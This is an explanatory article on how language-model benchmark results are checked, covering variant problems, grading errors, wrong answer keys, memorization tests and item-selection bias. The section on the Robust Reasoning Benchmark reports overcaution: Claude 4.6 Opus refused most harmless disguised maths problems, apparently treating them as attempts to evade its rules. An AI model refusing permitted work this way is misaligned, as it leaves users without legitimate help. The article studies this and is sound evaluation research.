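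The third analysis avoids most of these problems. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran 20 of the open models. They used a mixed model, a statistical method that gives each template its own level of difficulty and estimates how much being a variant changes the odds of a correct answer. They calculated margins of error by resampling whole templates 2,000 times. Eight models showed a significant effect, compared with about one expected by chance.

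They also confirmed a flaw that Ivanova and colleagues had suspected in the templates, which tend to produce problems with larger numbers than the originals. In one template, the original problem has 62 toys, but the variants have between 100 and 500. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that the larger numbers would lower Phi-3.5-mini's chance of doing that problem's three sums correctly from 86.6% to 82.1%, even if it set them up perfectly. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the chance would fall only from 99.0% to 98.2%.

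When Długosz and colleagues adjusted for the size of the numbers, four of the eight effects were no longer significant. Those four may not be entirely due to arithmetic, because this kind of adjustment also makes a real effect harder to detect. In five of the eight models, the effect was also no longer significant under any of the four new formats for the prompt's worked examples. So the drop is probably real for some small models from 2024, but part of it comes from harder arithmetic and part may depend on the prompt. It is weak evidence for a claim about language models in general, and GPT-4o's performance hardly dropped.

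### Irrelevant remarks in a problem

Accuracy fell most when the problem included an irrelevant remark. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is still 190, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Phi-3-mini's accuracy fell by more than 60 points, and even o1-preview's fell by almost 20. Ivanova and colleagues found these drops significant for every model, so noise cannot explain them.

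Flawed test items could create a false gap. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* repeated the test in March 2026 with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released the original problems, so the new test used 945 remarks that Opus 4.6 wrote and that were meant to be irrelevant. Scores fell about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then checked the remarks and judged only 117 (12%) to be irrelevant. On the problems with those remarks, the three models' scores fell by 0 to 2 points, a drop that is not distinguishable from zero.

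GPT-4o was in both studies, so newer models cannot fully explain why the drop disappeared. Many of the rejected remarks were ambiguous. In one, a later review had changed three of a player's baskets from three-pointers to two-pointers, which could well affect the total.

However, the checking may also have removed fair items. GPT-5.5 and a second checker, Opus, often disagreed. One kept 12% of the remarks and the other 36%, although the drop was close to zero with either selection. A model that would be misled by a remark may also tend to call it ambiguous, so the filter could have left mainly the easy ones. Nobody tested people on the problems, though a careful person would surely count a small kiwi as a kiwi. With only 117 problems, a real drop of a few points could go unnoticed.

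GSM-Symbolic is therefore better evidence about the models of 2024 than about current ones. Such findings often go out of date quickly. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 published claims about language models on 20 models released up to September 2026. The effect had largely disappeared for 44% of the claims, including five of the nine about reasoning.

### How a grader can create a gap

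Suppose a model is 80% accurate on both the original and paraphrased questions, but the grader wrongly rejects one in ten of its correct answers to the paraphrases and none of those to the originals. The model will score 80% on the originals and 72% on the paraphrases, and the whole 8-point gap will come from grading errors. This can easily happen, because a new wording can change the form of a reply. A model may answer one prompt with a bare number and another with a full sentence, and a simple grading program may recognize only the number.

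Truong's *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a grader that expects "4" and rejects "4.00". In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models agreed on "1, 2, and 4", and the grader marked them wrong because the key had "1, 2, 4". They also gave an energy as 1900 kJ/mol when the key had 11.44 kJ/g, the same quantity in a different unit. A better grader would accept "1, 2, and 4", but someone has to reread the question to decide whether the answer in kJ/mol deserves credit.

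Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, investigated how much of the apparent effect of wording comes from scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. The templates differed in the wording of the instruction, how they asked for the answer, and details such as whether the options were labelled with letters or numbers. They scored the replies both with the usual fixed rules and with a model grader, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which compared each reply with the correct answer.

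For Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, accuracy under the fixed rules ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the model grader, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the model grader, but that is impossible with so small a standard deviation and is probably a misprint for 1.7.)

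Rankings became steadier too. In this table, a correlation of 1 means the models rank in the same order under every template. The last column comes from human graders, who marked one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Rank correlation, fixed rules | Rank correlation, model grader | Questions with the same human verdict under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
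| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | no fixed rules | 0.81 | 88% |

The first three rows cover the four open models, the only ones that Hua and colleagues could score both ways on those benchmarks. They also report a correlation of 0.90 for GPQA-Diamond when the model grader scores all seven models. But adding three stronger models makes the ranking easier to preserve, so 0.50 is the fair figure to compare with 0.15.

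In the first three rows, more changed than the grader. On these multiple-choice tests, the fixed rule scored the option the model rated most probable, while the model grader scored an answer the model had written, so the improvement could come from letting the model write. NarrativeQA and MATH give a cleaner comparison. On NarrativeQA, the model grader made rankings much steadier than the fixed rule, which counted words shared with the correct answer. On MATH, a carefully built program that recognizes equivalent expressions did just as well as the model grader, so evaluators may need only a better program.

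Hua and colleagues conclude that templates have minimal effect on whether answers are correct. The human verdicts support this for average scores but not for individual questions. Rigid scoring exaggerated the effect of wording, but the human verdicts still changed with the template on 27% of questions across all the benchmarks and on almost half of those in GPQA-Diamond. This fits the results from paraphrased questions, where gains and losses often cancel out in the average.

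### How reliable model graders are

A language model that replaces a fixed grading rule can itself be sensitive to wording. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested 25 graders from six providers on 880 items that people had already labelled. In one pair of instructions, one version asked whether a statement was "factually correct" and the other whether it was "accurate". Rewording the instructions reduced agreement more than repeating the same instructions did on all four grading tasks, and on two of them the effect passed the threshold the researchers had set for practical importance. The effect was largest when graders rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, roughly three times the next largest. Larger models within a family were not reliably more consistent.

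This does not directly contradict Hua and colleagues, whose grader had the correct answer and only had to decide whether the reply matched it. Bellibatlu and colleagues' graders had to judge truth or quality without a key, which leaves more room for doubt. Hua and colleagues also repeated their ARC-Challenge analysis with GPT-4o mini as the grader and got almost the same scores, but they did not test how much rewording the grader's instructions would matter.

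Bellibatlu and colleagues had to withdraw an earlier version of their benchmark, partly because one of its grading instructions swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no". Graders that correctly followed both versions of the instruction gave opposite answers, which the scoring counted as inconsistency. Paraphrased grading instructions need to be checked for changes in meaning, like any other paraphrase.

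A June 2026 study by Yagubyan suggests that graders can also be unreliable when the wording stays the same. Two small OpenAI models compared pairs of answers to 29 questions, 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the majority verdict for that question. The median was only 4% to 6%, so most of the disagreement came from a few questions. A majority vote needed 11 runs on average to have a 95% chance of matching the majority verdict from all 50.

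The 13.6% is probably an overestimate of random noise. Yagubyan chose answers of nearly equal quality. The order of the two answers also varied at random between runs, and one model tended to prefer the first answer, so order may explain some of the changed verdicts. Yagubyan also reports that an equivalent prompt changed the majority verdict in five of 20 cases (25%). Each prompt had only 20 runs, so chance could account for some of these changes when the vote was close.

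### Wrong answer keys

Better grading can't help if the answer key is wrong. Yue and Vance, of the University of Colorado Boulder, gave 5,406 MMLU questions to 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), all 12 models agreed on an answer that differed from the key on 69 questions. The key was wrong on 63 of these, and the other six remain unresolved. In one question, the United States imports an entertainment system made in China. The keyed answer was that both net exports and GDP fall, but the models correctly answered that only net exports fall.

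Unanimous disagreement with the key was therefore a very good sign of an error, but it missed most errors. An earlier expert review, MMLU-Redux, had corrected 85 keys among the same questions, and the models unanimously disagreed with the original key in only 34 of those cases. Together, the two efforts found at least 114 wrong keys, about 2% of the questions, which is enough to matter when models' scores differ by a point or two.

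When models agree on an answer that differs from the key, this suggests that the key is wrong but doesn't prove it. In *From Small to Large* (2026), there were 94 medical questions on which all 12 models were marked wrong and at least eight gave the same answer. Claude Opus 5.5 and a second reviewer instructed to defend the key both found fault with the key in 59 of these (63%). Models also tend to make the same mistakes, so a person still has to check each disputed key. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), when two of the three models were both wrong about an image, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with about 26% expected by chance.

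Removing all 125 faulty items in the medical study raised every model's score by two to three points but barely changed the models' ranking. A wrong answer key can do more damage in a test with variants. If a model gives the key's wrong answer to the base task and the true answer to the paraphrase, the first is marked correct and the second incorrect, so an improvement is scored as a decline.

### An order for the checks

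Evaluators save work by checking the answer key first, then whether the program found the answer in each reply, and then the grader's verdicts, before they repeat runs and finally apply a statistical test. Repeating a run does not reveal a wrong key, and a statistical test does not distinguish a grading error from a failure of the model.

Whoever checks the grading should examine gains as carefully as losses, because rereading only the losses will find only errors that made the gap too large. They should not know which wording each reply belongs to, and should also read a random sample of the pairs whose results agreed.

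Applied to the 100 pairs, with invented findings, the checks might go like this:

| Check | Finding | Lost | Gained | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before checking | | 12 | 4 | 8 points |
| Answer key | One key is wrong, and the model's answer to the paraphrase was the true one | 11 | 5 | 6 points |
| Extraction | The program missed the correct answer in two replies to paraphrases | 9 | 5 | 4 points |
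| Grader | The grader accepted a wrong answer to one paraphrase | 9 | 4 | 5 points |
| Repeat runs | Results change on 10 tasks when the original wording is repeated, and on 13 when it is reworded | 9 | 4 | 5 points |
| Test | The exact test gives *p* ≈ 0.27 | 9 | 4 | 5 points |

The remaining gap could easily be due to chance, but the 95% interval of about −2 to 12 points does not rule out a real one. If the true gap is 5 points and results change at the same rate, the evaluator needs about 400 base tasks for an 80% chance of detecting it.

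## Finding out why a model fails a variant

A gap that remains after the checks for noise and grading errors can still have several causes, each with its own control:

| Explanation | What went wrong | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | The model remembered the answer to the original and has nothing to recall for the variant | Compare problems that are probably in the training data with similar ones that probably are not |
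| Misapplied method | The model used a method that works for the original but not for the variant | Check whether the wrong answer would be right for the original, and put the same change into an unfamiliar problem |
| Harder variant | The model chose a suitable method but could not carry it out | Use unfamiliar problems of the same difficulty, or test people on both versions |
| Ambiguous variant | The model answered a different but reasonable reading | Have people answer without seeing the key, or reword the variant so that it has one reading |
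| Too little reasoning | The model stopped early or ran out of room | Give the same model more room to reason |

Only contamination and a misapplied method count as shallow pattern use, because the other three causes would also lower the score of a model that fully understood the original task.

### Edits that keep or defeat the method

In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (February 2025) had 12 doctoral students write two edited versions of each of 279 competition problems from the hardest level of MATH. A simple edit, such as a new number, can still be solved by the usual method. A hard edit also changes only a little of the text, but the usual method no longer works. Both edits change the correct answer. The models could reason in writing but were not allowed to run code, because a short program could solve many of the problems by trying every case.

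Five of the 18 models scored as follows:

| Model | Originals | Simple edits | Hard edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |

o1-mini lost nothing on the simple edits, so a change in the text and the answer did no harm in itself. On the hard edits it lost about 16 points. A model that applied remembered methods without checking them would lose points here, but so would a model that had never seen the originals, because the annotators deliberately made these problems harder. They raised the degree of polynomials, removed symmetries that had simplified the work, and chose numbers too large for trying every case.

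The 16 points therefore reflect both difficulty and misapplied memory, and the three scores can't show how much each contributes. Measuring that would require problems as hard as the hard edits but without a familiar original, or human scores on all three versions.

### Comparing training problems with test problems

MATH has a public training set and a public test set, and developers are supposed to keep the test set out of training. Of the 279 original problems, 164 come from the training set and 115 from the test set. If a model has memorized answers to the training problems, simple edits should lower its score on those problems but not on the test problems.

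| Model | Training problems, original | Training problems, simple edit | Test problems, original | Test problems, simple edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath 13B | 32.3% | 7.3% | 5.2% | 7.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.1% | 35.4% | 24.3% | 26.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.8% | 57.3% | 67.0% | 60.0% |
| o1-mini | 93.9% | 93.3% | 94.8% | 97.4% |

MetaMath, a small model specialized in mathematics, fits this prediction closely. It solved 53 of the training problems but only 12 after edits that left the method unchanged, while its test score hardly changed. Llama 3.1 8B shows the same pattern, but less strongly.

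o1-mini barely changed on either set. Its loss on the hard edits was also no larger for training problems (14.6 points) than for test problems (17.4 points), so memory of particular training problems is an unlikely cause of that loss.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results are harder to interpret because its score fell by similar amounts on both sets. The simple edits may have made the problems slightly harder, or the model may have trained on both sets, since the test problems have been online since 2021. This comparison is useful only if one set is new to the model, so problems published after its training ended are a safer choice.

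### Reading the wrong answers

In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table, three are picked at random, and the task is to find the probability that they are in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to pick three people and ten sets of consecutive seats, so the answer is 10/120, or 1/12. In the hard edit, the three give presentations in a set order, and the first must sit next to the second and the second next to the third. The second presenter must therefore be in the middle, which is true of a third of the possible orders, so the answer is a third of 1/12, or 1/36.

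Claude 3.5 Sonnet reasoned correctly that the three must be in consecutive seats, then ignored the order and answered 1/12. This is the right answer to the original problem, as one would expect if Claude had misapplied the original's method. But someone who had never seen the original could make the same mistake. When Huang and colleagues ran the edited problem 20 times, Claude got it right ten times and made this mistake in only three of the ten wrong answers.

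A model can also work with the changed problem but still answer the question the original asked. Another original asks for all the integers that satisfy an equation, and its hard edit changes the equation and asks for only the smallest integer. o1-mini answered "10 and 13", the integers that satisfy the new equation, when the correct answer was just 10. It made this mistake in five of 20 runs.

Huang and colleagues read 20 failures per model to estimate how common such errors were. They chose hard edits that the model had failed despite solving the original or its simple edit. They attributed about 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorization. With such small samples, the true shares could be anywhere from about 19% to 64% for o1-mini and 9% to 49% for Claude.

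o1-mini had 56 failures of this kind. If 40% of them came from memorization, that would be about 22 problems, or 8 of the 16 points it lost. Given the uncertainty, the contribution could be as low as 4 points or as high as 13. The reading also required judgment, because many of the errors had more than one cause.

Counting the wrong answers that exactly match the original's answer requires no judgment. On the hard edits, nine of o1-mini's 60 errors (15%) and 13 of Claude's 171 (8%) matched. Claude's figure was 5% on the simple edits, so some of its matches may be coincidence. The count also misses errors like "10 and 13".

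Huang and colleagues also tried putting the original problem and its solution in the prompt. This corrected 24 of o1-mini's answers to the hard edits and made 24 correct ones wrong. They attribute the new errors to the example misleading the model, but they did not repeat the runs to see how many answers would have changed anyway. Both models also scored higher with the original in the prompt than with a random problem from the same subject (78.5% against 76.0% for o1-mini, and 49.5% against 40.9% for Claude). If the models had mostly copied the example's method, the original should have led to the lower scores.

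### Familiar puzzles made easier

Difficulty is a less plausible explanation for a failure when the variant is easier than the original. For *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) collected 25 well-known puzzles and wrote 149 altered versions, trying to make them as trivial as possible. In one altered version of a puzzle about measuring out four litres of water, one jug already holds exactly four litres, so the solver does not need to pour anything.

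The leading models solved nearly all the original puzzles but far fewer of the altered ones. Three people marked the answers of six closed models. The table pairs each company's reasoning or stronger model with another of its models:

| Models compared | Accuracy | Only the first was right | Only the second was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and GPT-4o | 59.7% and 29.5% | 48 puzzles | 3 puzzles |
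| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58.4% and 48.3% | 33 puzzles | 18 puzzles |
| Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.4% and 46.3% | 37 puzzles | 25 puzzles |

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues present these pairs as a comparison of "thinking" and "non-thinking" models. Chance could easily explain the difference between the Claude models, but o3's lead is too large for that. Each pair consists of two different models, though, so training or size could account for some of the difference. To test properly whether too little reasoning causes the failures, researchers would need to run one model at several levels of reasoning effort.

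Some errors clearly come from a memorized version of the task. In a familiar riddle, a condemned man must choose between a room of raging fires, a room of armed shooters and a room of lions that have not eaten for three years. The lions are the safe choice because they have starved to death. When the riddle was changed to say three days, one model chose the lions and explained that they would probably be dead by then. The choice itself proves little, since no room in the altered version is obviously safe, but the explanation is better evidence of memorization because it makes sense only for the original.

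Other items are ambiguous. In one, three ants on the corners of a triangle "randomly pick the clockwise direction", and the solver must give the probability that two of them collide. The expected answer is 0, because all the ants walk the same way. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic answered 3/4, which is correct if each ant picks a direction at random. They may have recalled the familiar puzzle, but a careful reader might also conclude that the writer meant a random choice, because nobody can randomly pick a direction that is already fixed.

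In another puzzle, a dog crosses a river in heavy rain without wetting its fur, and the expected answer is that the dog is bald. Many other explanations would fit, but the graders accepted only answers with the same meaning as the expected one. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues rewrote 43 of the more open-ended versions to limit the possible answers. In the rewritten dog puzzle, the model has to choose which is more likely: that the river is frozen, as in the familiar version, or that the dog is bald. Comparing a model's results on the open-ended and rewritten versions shows how much of its failure comes from ambiguity.

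They also tried a prompt that told models not to assume standard interpretations or rely on memorized solutions. It raised the accuracy of five small open models by 5 to 10 points, and the best of them, Qwen 2.5 7B, went from 49.7% to 56.4%. If these models had mainly been correcting what they took for misprints, the gain would probably have been larger. The prompt also told them to work step by step and check the result, which may have caused the gain instead.

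### Disguised text and newer models

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, April 2026) disguised the text of problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions while keeping the problems and their answers the same. It used 13 reversible changes, such as spelling every word backwards, alternating a problem's words with those of another problem, or writing the text along a winding path through a grid. In most cases, the prompt explained how to undo the change.

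| Model | Average drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 47% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 52% |
| Nemotron 7B | 53% |

Claude's drop came mostly from refusals, so it is not evidence of weak mathematics. The model declined most of the prompts that required rearranging characters, and Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety training led it to treat these prompts as attempts to get around its rules. Evaluators should therefore count refusals separately from wrong answers.

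For the other models, the scores depend on both decoding the text and solving the problem. On the 2024 problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% when the text wound along the rows of the grid and 65% when it wound along the columns. The mathematics was the same, so the difference must come from the decoding or the effort it required. Asking the model only to write out the decoded problem would show where it failed.

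Some open models may also have failed because they ran out of tokens. Nemotron 7B wrote an average of 27,000 tokens on one of the grid layouts without getting any answers right. Golikov and colleagues attribute this to unproductive loops, but they also counted replies cut off at 32,000 tokens as failures. Raising the limit would show whether any of those replies eventually reach an answer.

In a separate test with undisguised problems, the open models did worse on the last of several problems in one prompt. Golikov and colleagues attribute this to attention to the earlier problems, which made up 10% to 16.5% of total attention in the middle and later layers. But measuring attention does not show that it caused the errors. The models also reason less about each problem when a prompt contains several, which could have the same effect.

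GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus are the newest models tested in these studies, though later models have overtaken them. The small average drops for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are good evidence against a general dependence on familiar formatting, but they don't show how either model would respond to an edit that stops the usual method from working.

### Tasks with changed rules

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, had earlier studied how much models depend on familiar conditions by changing the rules of 11 tasks. They call the changed versions counterfactual tasks, and most are semantic flips. One is addition in base 9, which has no digit 9, so counting goes from 8 to 10 and 45 + 38 is 84 instead of 83. Others use a version of Python that numbers lists from 1 instead of 0, or a chessboard with the knights and bishops swapped.

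A model might fail such a task because it has not understood the new rule. Wu and colleagues therefore added comprehension checks, much simpler questions that depend on the same rule. For base 9, they asked for the next number after a given one. GPT-4 usually passed these checks but still did worse on the changed tasks than on the ordinary ones. It generally did better than guessing, so some of its ability carried over.

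The changed tasks may also be harder. Sums in base 9 have more digits on average, and someone who has learned a melody in one key has to recall it and shift every note before naming one in another key. Wu and colleagues discuss both problems. Their best evidence that familiarity matters is that all the models did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which hardly anyone uses. Base 16 has five more digits to learn than base 11, so difficulty alone would probably have produced the opposite result. But people also do better at what they have practised, so this effect does not prove that a model lacks a general method.

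Giving the models up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap for addition without closing it. Wu and colleagues suggest that people could adapt to the changed rules given enough time, but did not test this.

### The dispute over letter strings

Researchers tested people in a related dispute about analogies. In the puzzle "a b c d becomes a b c e, so what does i j k l become?", most people answer "i j k m". Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported in 2023 that GPT-3 matched or beat people on such puzzles. In their *Response* (2023), Hodel and West objected that the model might be reproducing its training data, and they retested it with a shuffled alphabet.

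Suppose the letters *e* and *m* trade places in the alphabet. The letter after *d* is now *m*, so "a b c d" becomes "a b c m", and "i j k l" should become "i j k e". A model that answers "i j k m" has used the ordinary alphabet.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave 263 people and three GPT models puzzles with ordinary alphabets, shuffled alphabets and invented sequences of symbols. On the simplest puzzles, people averaged 75.4% and did about equally well with every alphabet. GPT-4 averaged 45.2% and did worse with the unfamiliar alphabets, especially the symbols. In a comprehension check, the models could usually name the letter before or after a given one.

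Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) proposed a different cause in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, their reply to Hodel and West and to an earlier paper by Lewis and Mitchell. To solve these puzzles, a model has to find each letter's position in an unfamiliar list, and language models are bad at counting. When the researchers let GPT-4 write and run code, it used the code to look up the positions and did about as well as people.

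In that comparison, the version without code was told to give only the answer, while the version with code usually reasoned at length before answering. The improvement could therefore come from the written reasoning or from the ability to count with code. Testing a third version that could reason in writing but not run code would separate the two effects. The version with code also attempted only 120 puzzles, so a moderate difference between it and people could have gone unnoticed.

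Counting is a less obvious explanation for another result from Lewis and Mitchell. In a digit matrix, the solver works out the rule behind a three-by-three grid of digits and fills in the blank, normally at the bottom right. Lewis and Mitchell moved the blank in one variant and replaced the digits with symbols in another.

| Version of the digit matrices | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.5% | 81.0% |
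| Blank in another position | 77.1% | 47.7% |
| Symbols in place of digits | 70.4% | 79.2% |

Moving the blank lowered GPT-4's score by 33 points but did not lower people's scores, so the variant was neither ambiguous nor harder for people. GPT-4 also found the blank in all nine checks. But its prompt asked for only the answer, as briefly as possible, so it may have failed because it did too little reasoning. A model that answers immediately may depend on the preceding pattern leading straight into the blank.

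Both sides agree that GPT-4's scores fell on the shuffled alphabets, but they disagree about what the drop shows. For someone who wants a model to solve these puzzles without tools, it does not matter which step fails. Webb and colleagues, however, were defending a claim about analogy, and a failure to count is not evidence against that claim.

### What human failures on the same variants imply

Hodel and West used human performance to check that their puzzles were valid, not as a standard for the model to reach. If people also fail a variant, it may be unclear or hard, and the model's failure is weak evidence that it relies on memory. For example, on the harder letter-string puzzles that combine three changes, people scored 26.0% and GPT-4 scored 19.5%. Neither did much worse with a shuffled alphabet, but this isn't evidence of robustness because their scores were already low and had little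 room to fall.

People's wrong answers are also informative. According to Webb and colleagues, 46% of GPT-4's errors when using code followed a valid but less abstract rule, compared with 39% of people's errors in the earlier study by Lewis and Mitchell. If many people give the same wrong answer as the model, it may be a reasonable reading that the answer key excludes, or it may come from a habit that people and models share, since people also apply familiar methods in the wrong place. If most people answered 1/12 to the edited seating problem, the model's 1/12 would still be a mistake, but it would no longer point to its training data in particular.

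When people succeed on a variant that the model fails, evaluators can rule out ambiguity and general difficulty, but not difficulties specific to the model. For instance, language models process text in pieces that often contain several letters, so a word spelled backwards may be much harder for them than for a person. The comparison is also fair only if people and models have the same instructions and similar opportunities to work out the answer. *PHANTOM RECALL* describes the models as doing much worse than people, but the three people whose judgments produced its accuracy figures were marking answers, not solving puzzles.

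### Memory and ability in the same model

The strongest test for memorization is to train a model on the originals. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) did this in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, using puzzles in which every character is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. The solver has to work out which characters are which from their statements. A program generated the puzzles, changed single statements to alter the answer while keeping the difficulty similar, and calculated the new answers.

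Their memorization score is the share of all puzzles that a model solves in the original but not consistently after a change:

memorization score = (originals solved − originals also solved after the change) / all originals

For the invented set of 100 base tasks and paraphrases, this would be (80 − 68)/100, or 12%. A positive score isn't enough to show memorization, because a model that makes random mistakes also gets one. Xie and colleagues therefore compared scores on puzzles from the training set with scores on puzzles the model had never seen, taking the excess on the training puzzles as evidence of memorization. After training, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini generally scored higher on the training puzzles, reaching about 50% on those with eight characters.

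The models also got better at puzzles they had not seen, including puzzles with more or fewer characters than those in training. They improved even when the training data gave only the answers and no reasoning. During Llama's training, its memorization score rose even though it failed the changed versions of a smaller share of the puzzles it had solved. This happened because the score also depends on how many originals the model solves. Suppose a model at first solves 40% of the originals and fails the changed versions of 80% of those, and later solves all the originals and fails the changed versions of 50%. Its score rises from 32% to 50%, although it has become more consistent. Evidence that a model remembers some answers therefore doesn't show that it is unable to work them out.

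Accuracy fell almost to zero on puzzles in which knights lie and knaves tell the truth. Xie and colleagues suggest that the models associated knights with honesty and ignored the new definition. If so, the errors came from a shallow pattern rather than from memory of any particular puzzle.

### When to call a failure shallow pattern use

The label is warranted when the wrong answers fit the old task, the model passes matched controls, and the variant is no harder than the original. Evaluators can test all three together by making the same edit to familiar problems and to new ones with the same structure. For the books problem, a new counterpart might describe four planks, with different numbers and a story that does not appear online. With 100 problems of each kind, the results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

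| | "Thinner" | "Thicker" | Wrong answers to "thicker" that would be right for "thinner" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar problems | 95% | 70% | 24 of 30 |
| New problems | 93% | 90% | 2 of 10 |

The edit lowers the model's score by 25 points on the familiar problems but only 3 on the new ones. The model can therefore read "thicker" and do the arithmetic, but something about the familiar problems leads it to the old answer. The 22-point difference has a 95% interval of roughly 9 to 35, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If the model had also scored 72% on the new "thicker" problems, the edit itself would be the likely cause of the drop.

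None of the studies described here meets all three conditions for a current model. *MATH-Perturb* has matched controls in its simple edits, but its hard edits are more difficult. *PHANTOM RECALL* has easy variants, but some are ambiguous. Xie and colleagues controlled both training and difficulty, but only for models they had trained on the puzzles.

Evaluators should also repeat the test at a higher reasoning setting. If the model stops giving the old answers, it has a method that works but does not always use it, and the finding applies only to the lower setting.

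## Judging how far a result carries

Even when a gap is real and evaluators know its cause, the result still comes from particular items chosen in a particular way. People who quote it usually want to know something broader, such as how often a model will make mistakes in their own work or which model is the most reliable. Humanity's First Exam, a benchmark of easy questions that Google DeepMind released on 24 November 2026, is a good case for working out which broader conclusions a result supports.

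### A test made of easy questions

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people should find easy. In one, the model has to name the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign. In another, it has to count how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families of four. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, each family has a base task and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. These variants can differ from the base task more than paraphrases would, because a picture with different objects can have a different correct answer.

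The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. When they had to get whole families right, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7% on families, and the weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%.

The family score is a strict joint score. As Faisal explains, a model needs 16 correct answers to get a family right, four to each of its four prompts. If *q* is the model's accuracy on a single try, the independence baseline is therefore *q*¹⁶:

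| | Accuracy on a single try | Independence baseline | Observed family score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model | 97.8% | 70% | 92.4% |
| The five best models | 96% to 98% | 52% to 72% | 80.5% to 92.4% |
| The people who checked the base tasks | 90.8% | 21% | not measured |

The best models did much better than the baseline, so their mistakes are concentrated in a few families. If the same number of mistakes had been spread randomly across families, the family scores would have been at least 20 points lower. The drop from about 97% to 86% is therefore not evidence that the variants caused extra errors.

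The last row of the table gives a reason for caution about the human comparison. At least three out of four people answered each base task correctly, but their average on a single attempt was 90.8%, below that of the best models. Someone with that accuracy and unrelated errors would get only 21% of families right, close to the weakest model's score. People's errors are probably not unrelated either, because a person who has solved a puzzle once will usually solve it again. But nobody gave people all 16 attempts, so there is no human family score to compare with the models' 85.8%.

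The family score also combines inconsistency between repeated attempts at one prompt with inconsistency between related prompts. Suppose a model gets 96% of individual prompts right four times in a row. If its failures on related prompts were independent, it would get 0.96⁴, or 85%, of four-prompt families right. A family score well above 85% would mean that failures tend to occur together in the same families, and so that some kinds of task are hard for the model in every version.

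A model that makes one mistake in its 24 answers to a family probably loses two-thirds of the credit for it. Faisal reports that each model answered each prompt six times, so the score presumably averages over all the ways of choosing four of the six answers. A plain count of families could not produce 92.4%, because 125 out of 136 is 91.9% and 126 is 92.6%.

Kelly and colleagues emphasize the "Family Reliability Gap", the difference between the family score and a lenient score that gives credit for succeeding at least once. It ranges from 7.6 to 80.1 points across the 18 models. A high lenient score is easy to reach, since a model that answers a prompt correctly half the time has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts. For the 12 models the researchers chose as representative, the lenient score was between 98.5% and 100%. The gap is therefore roughly 100% minus the family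 score, and adds almost no information to it.

### Questions chosen because models failed them

DeepMind's researchers wrote new base tasks in May and June 2026 and tried each on five models: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. They kept a task only if at least one of these models failed at least once in four attempts. They also required "shock value", meaning that a failure should look absurd in a model that can do much harder things.

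This finds weak spots efficiently, because a task that every model always gets right takes time to run and reveals no weaknesses. But it makes the score a poor estimate of how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Suppose that out of 1,000 easy questions, the five models always get 900 right, and each model has a 10% chance of getting any one of the other 100 wrong. Their error rate is 1%. The screening would reject all of the 900 and keep about 88 of the 100, so the same models would have an error rate of 10% on the finished test.

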